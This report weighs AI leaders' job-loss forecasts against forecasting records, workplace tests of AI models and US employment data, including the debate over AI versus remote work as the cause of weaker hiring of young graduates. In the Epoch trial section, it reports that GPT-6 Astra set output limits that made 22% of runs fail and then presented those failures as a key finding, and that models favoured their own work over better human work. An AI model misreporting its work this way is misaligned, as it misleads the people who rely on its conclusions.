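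The desire to raise money could also explain both why AI leaders predict job losses and why they stop, so it doesn't help anyone judge which statement to believe. When Altman withdrew his warning, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly at a valuation of $1 trillion. 凤凰网, citing Business Insider, reported that AI leaders have been talking less about lost jobs because of such share sales.

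Many people in this argument have money at stake. Microsoft sells AI tools for office work, and Aschenbrenner has founded an AI investment firm, according to the AI Prophecy Index. Griffin charges investors for the judgement of the people he employs. These interests don't show that any of them is wrong, but they make a statement against the speaker's own interest more persuasive. Griffin made one four months after Davos, when he said AI was automating highly skilled work at his own firm.

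### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters' past accuracy is a better guide to their reliability than their motives are. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had expected far too little progress, AI experts somewhat too little, and company leaders slightly too much.

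Some of the misses were very large. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check. Todd had forecast that AI would solve 32% of them by the end of 2026, more than most people expected, and it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

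Todd chose which forecasts to score, and some were his own, so his results should be compared with others'. The research group Epoch AI looked at a survey of forecasts for 2025 and found that the median was close to the actual result on several tests. On FrontierMath, for example, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also says that forecasters were about right on such tests in 2025, but too low on revenue. The claim that "almost everyone underestimated it" is therefore too sweeping for 2025, though neither account finds that forecasters expected too much of the models.

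Company leaders' forecasts score well in Todd's assessment, but they may still prove less accurate than Griffin's. Todd found that what the leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. If longer forecasts slip in the same proportion, Suleyman's 18 months could stretch to August 2030. A three-year forecast could take nine years, missing Griffin's deadline by six, and still count as only slightly too optimistic by this standard.

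Hardly any of this concerns jobs. Mathematics scores measure ability, and revenue measures what customers pay for AI, not whether they employ fewer people. Todd's closest measure of use at work is the share of work tasks done with AI's help, which reached 5.7% by the end of 2025. Most forecasters had expected 4%, but AI still had no part in about 94% of tasks. Most forecasters had also expected no large effect on employment by now, and Todd says there hasn't been one. Altman had expected one, although by his own account he was roughly right about the technology.

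## What employment data and tests of AI at work show

In November 2026, the best AI models still could not do a small research group's work to the standard the group expects of its own staff. About a quarter of US businesses used AI, and US unemployment was lower than a year earlier. The main sign of harm is among people in their early twenties, whose employment has weakened in the occupations most exposed to AI. Economists disagree about how much of this weakening is due to AI.

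### Can AI do the work?

Epoch AI tested AI models on its own staff's tasks, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarised the first round in *The Epoch Brief* in October. In that round, six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee. It got one attempt per task and no human help. Each score was the share of Epoch's requirements for an employee's work that the model met. The highest-scoring models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

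Epoch published results for newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

A score of 82% does not mean that AI can do 82% of the job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in their October article, *We tried to automate Epoch*, that models may earn their points on the easier requirements, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on other models' output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models, which a manager who read only the conclusions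 would have believed. In the November round, models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to check its own work is a weak safeguard.

But the trial also understates what AI does at Epoch. The researchers dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If they drop every task that AI can do reliably, the models will keep failing the remaining tasks even as the staff do less of the work. The trial also bans human help, so a draft that meets 82% of the requirements counts as a failure, even though it could save an employee most of a day.

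Scores are much lower on harder professional work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models in 11 fields, including finance, law, quantitative trading and chip design, and the best model scored 12%. Later in November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. The test's makers prepared its 206 tasks with 14 specialist data companies. They chose fields where the most capable AI would be worth the most money and left out government, real estate and insurance, so the 12% score is a poor guide to how AI would do in an average office.

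Routine computer use has improved far more. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, taking about 40 minutes per task. That is about six times the best score on the original OSWorld in April 2024, though the two tests differ. At Epoch, models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst on designing experiments and interpreting the results.

### Do employers hand the work over?

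According to the US Census Bureau's survey, about a quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup found in the third quarter of 2026 that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily.

The two surveys are compatible. The Census figure gives a bakery with four staff the same weight as a bank with 100,000, and larger firms are more likely to have someone using AI. Employees can also use a chatbot without their employer having decided to adopt AI. Neither survey measures how much work has shifted from people to AI, since someone who asks ChatGPT to tidy one email every morning counts as a daily user. But near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

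### Are fewer people employed?

The US unemployment rate fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, and the number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The unemployment rate is far below the 10% to 20% in Amodei's forecast, although his forecast extends to 2030.

Unemployment fell because fewer people were looking for work, not because more had found it. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labour force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one, shrank by 1 million over the year. The unemployed account for 0.9 million of that drop, so the number of people in work must have fallen by about 0.1 million. Employers also cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000.

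None of this points to AI in particular. People leave the labour force when they retire, emigrate, go back to college or give up looking for work. The number of people who wanted a job but were not looking for one fell by 547,000 in November, whereas mass discouragement would have raised it. Carl Weinberg, an economist Rainey quotes, called the report "awesomely strong" and said the economy was at or near full employment. But hourly wages rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, and employers desperate for staff would normally raise pay faster than that.

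Unemployment among recent US graduates aged 22 to 27 was 5.6% in March 2026, up from 3.6% in March 2019, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2026).

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI is behind some of this comes from the payroll company ADP. In the August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at the same set of firms, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work an LLM could take over, then compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with workers the same age in the other three.

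Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. The ratio between the two groups is

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81,

so employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace. By the same measure the gap was 15% in July 2025. The first version of the paper had a headline figure of 13%, but the authors calculated it differently, so the gap has not grown from 13% to 19%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

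Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. If hospitals hire more young nurses, the gap widens even if no young programmer loses a job. The gap also counts some people twice. The example of a hypothetical country shows how this happens and why national unemployment can hide the whole effect.

Suppose a country has a labour force of 1,000,000, of whom 40,000 (4.0%) are unemployed. Among its young workers, 20,000 have jobs in exposed occupations and 40,000 in less exposed ones. Employers then stop replacing some of the young people who leave exposed jobs, and youth employment in those occupations falls by 11.6% to 17,680. Of the 2,320 young people who would have had those jobs, 1,600 find work in less exposed occupations, where youth employment rises by 4% to 41,600. Youth employment in exposed occupations has therefore fallen by 15% relative to less exposed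 ones (0.884 / 1.04 = 0.85).

Only 720 people are left without work. If all of them keep looking, unemployment rises from 40,000 to 40,720, or from 4.0% to 4.07%, which hardly anyone reading the national figures would notice. But the rate among the 60,000 young workers rises by 1.2 percentage points. The relative fall is 15% instead of 11.6% because each of the 1,600 people who changed direction lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the comparison group.

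In the ADP data, too, the gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. This is one reason layoff announcements are poor evidence about AI, since a firm that hires ten graduates instead of twenty announces no layoffs. Announcements can also misstate the cause of cuts. A firm that hired too many people during the pandemic may prefer to blame AI because that makes it sound modern instead of badly run. Payroll records count the jobs correctly in both cases, but they don't show why the number changed.

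In a summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) set out the arguments on whether AI caused the gap, but do not say that it did. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allow for remote work and each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. It also kept widening long after rates had peaked. Employment has declined mostly in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, and is flat or rising where they use it to help them do the task themselves.

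But the gap shrinks after adjusting for education. That adjustment may remove a rival explanation, or it may remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is good at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach. Some of the differences between the occupations also began before ChatGPT. The gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed occupations.

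In a 2026 study of government records, Tucker at the US Census Bureau found broadly the same pattern by age and industry, though part of the decline in hiring may also predate ChatGPT.

### Studies that find little effect

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reached a very different result in Denmark. In 2023 and 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, matched the answers to official records, and compared people and workplaces that had adopted AI chatbots with those that had not. They found no effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates, which are much more precise than any in the ADP paper, ruled out an average change of more than 2%. But these are averages across workers of all ages who already had jobs, so they are better at detecting cuts to those jobs than at detecting whether employers offered fewer first jobs. The data also end before AI agents could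 do much office work.

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, tracks the mix of occupations across the US workforce. Martha Gimbel and her colleagues there reported in October 2025 that the mix had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did in the early years of the internet, and that some of the change had begun before the release. This comparison would show a sudden upheaval in office work, but it would probably miss a decline among 22-to-25-year-olds in some occupations because, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, national surveys are too imprecise for groups that small.

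These results do not contradict the ADP paper, which also finds no widespread job loss, but they do conflict with any claim that AI had already caused mass unemployment among office workers by then. The dispute is over AI's effect on young people, and Griffin has promoted the leading alternative explanation.

### The paper Griffin cited on remote work

At Goldman Sachs on June 2, 2026, Griffin said he was proud that Citadel had brought its staff back to the office five days a week so early. He cited a recent paper by "the Fed" on why fewer people under 30 had jobs, and said remote work was "a more important factor" than AI, according to the Goldman Sachs transcript. His description fits *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, which the New York Fed had published on its blog the day before. Natalia Emanuel, a New York Fed economist, wrote it with Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais.

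They compared jobs that people can do from home, such as software engineering, with jobs that they cannot, such as mechanical engineering. In jobs that can be done from home, unemployment among young graduates rose by almost one percentage point between 2017–19 and 2022–24, while it fell slightly among older workers. In the other jobs, the gap in unemployment between young and older workers widened in 2020 but soon closed. From this comparison, they estimate that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among all young graduates.

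They argue that this is because beginners are harder to train from a distance. At one large company they studied, people who sat near their colleagues got more feedback, and young workers benefited most. The company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed. After the offices reopened, it hired beginners again, except for teams whose members worked in different places.

Griffin reported the main result correctly. If remote work explains 64% of the rise, AI and everything else together explain 36%, so AI must be the smaller factor. According to the paper, the timing also suggests that remote work, not generative AI, caused most of the increase. But the paper describes the 64% as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it covers graduates aged 18 to 28, whereas Griffin spoke of "young Americans". The paper also presents its authors' views, not the Fed's.

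More importantly, he used the present tense for a calculation that only covers the years up to 2024. Emanuel and her co-authors say that AI may matter more in future, and Harrington told Michigan Public (*Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds*, 2026) that the story "could really change over the next few years". The same report mentions a London School of Economics working paper on new hires in four countries, which also found that remote work affected early-career hiring more clearly than AI did.

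Each side has tested the other's explanation. Emanuel and her co-authors still find their gap when they compare occupations equally exposed to AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find theirs when they account for remote work. The two explanations may be right for different years. Remote work jumped during the pandemic and stayed high, which can explain why young graduates fell behind and did not catch up. Remote work is a less natural explanation for a gap that kept widening between July 2025 and June 2026, when AI was improving quickly.

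### Citadel Securities against the Citrini scenario

In February 2026, Citadel Securities, the market maker that Griffin founded, publicly responded to "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". That essay, by the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah, is written as a memo from June 2028. In its scenario, AI agents replace white-collar workers so quickly that US unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, falls by 38%. Companies spend their savings from lower wage bills on more AI, which leads to more layoffs, and people who have lost good salaries stop paying their mortgages.

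*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Frank Flight, a strategist at the firm, replied to the essay. Flight pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers on Indeed were up 11% from a year earlier, and that daily use of generative AI at work was "unexpectedly stable". He argued that new technologies spread slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. He also argued that replacing office workers would require vastly more computing power, and that if this made computing more expensive than human labor for some tasks, employers would keep using people for them.

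The two statistics are less convincing than the argument. Job advertisements for engineers can rise overall while jobs for beginners fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also warn that AI can lead employers to post jobs they have less intention of filling. Stewart's figure suggests that AI use did not stay stable, if near-daily use has grown at work as well as at home.

Flight's point about cost has held up better, though not completely. Griffin said in June that nearly all available computing power was in use and that its price had risen more than people expected, and Kan and colleagues write that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. But Stewart also reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. A task can get cheaper even as computing gets more expensive. If an hour of computing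 costs twice as much but the task needs only a tenth of the computing it used to, the task costs a fifth of what it did. A job that is too expensive to automate with this year's best model may therefore be worth automating with a cheaper model next year.

Flight also argued that higher productivity lowers prices, leaving people more to spend, and that company profits are spent or invested too. He recalled that the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that productivity would bring a 15-hour working week. Productivity grew as Keynes expected, but people wanted more goods and services and kept working. Flight's argument is a good reply to Citrini's claim that spending would collapse, but it does not establish that the people who lose their jobs would share in the gains. Lichtenberg mentions Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, when output per person rose while wages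 stagnated.

The essay was a scenario, not a forecast, and it is set in June 2028, 18 months from now. To match it, US unemployment would have to rise by more than six percentage points by then. Unemployment has fallen since the essay appeared, and the November rate of 4.0% gives no sign that the spiral has begun.
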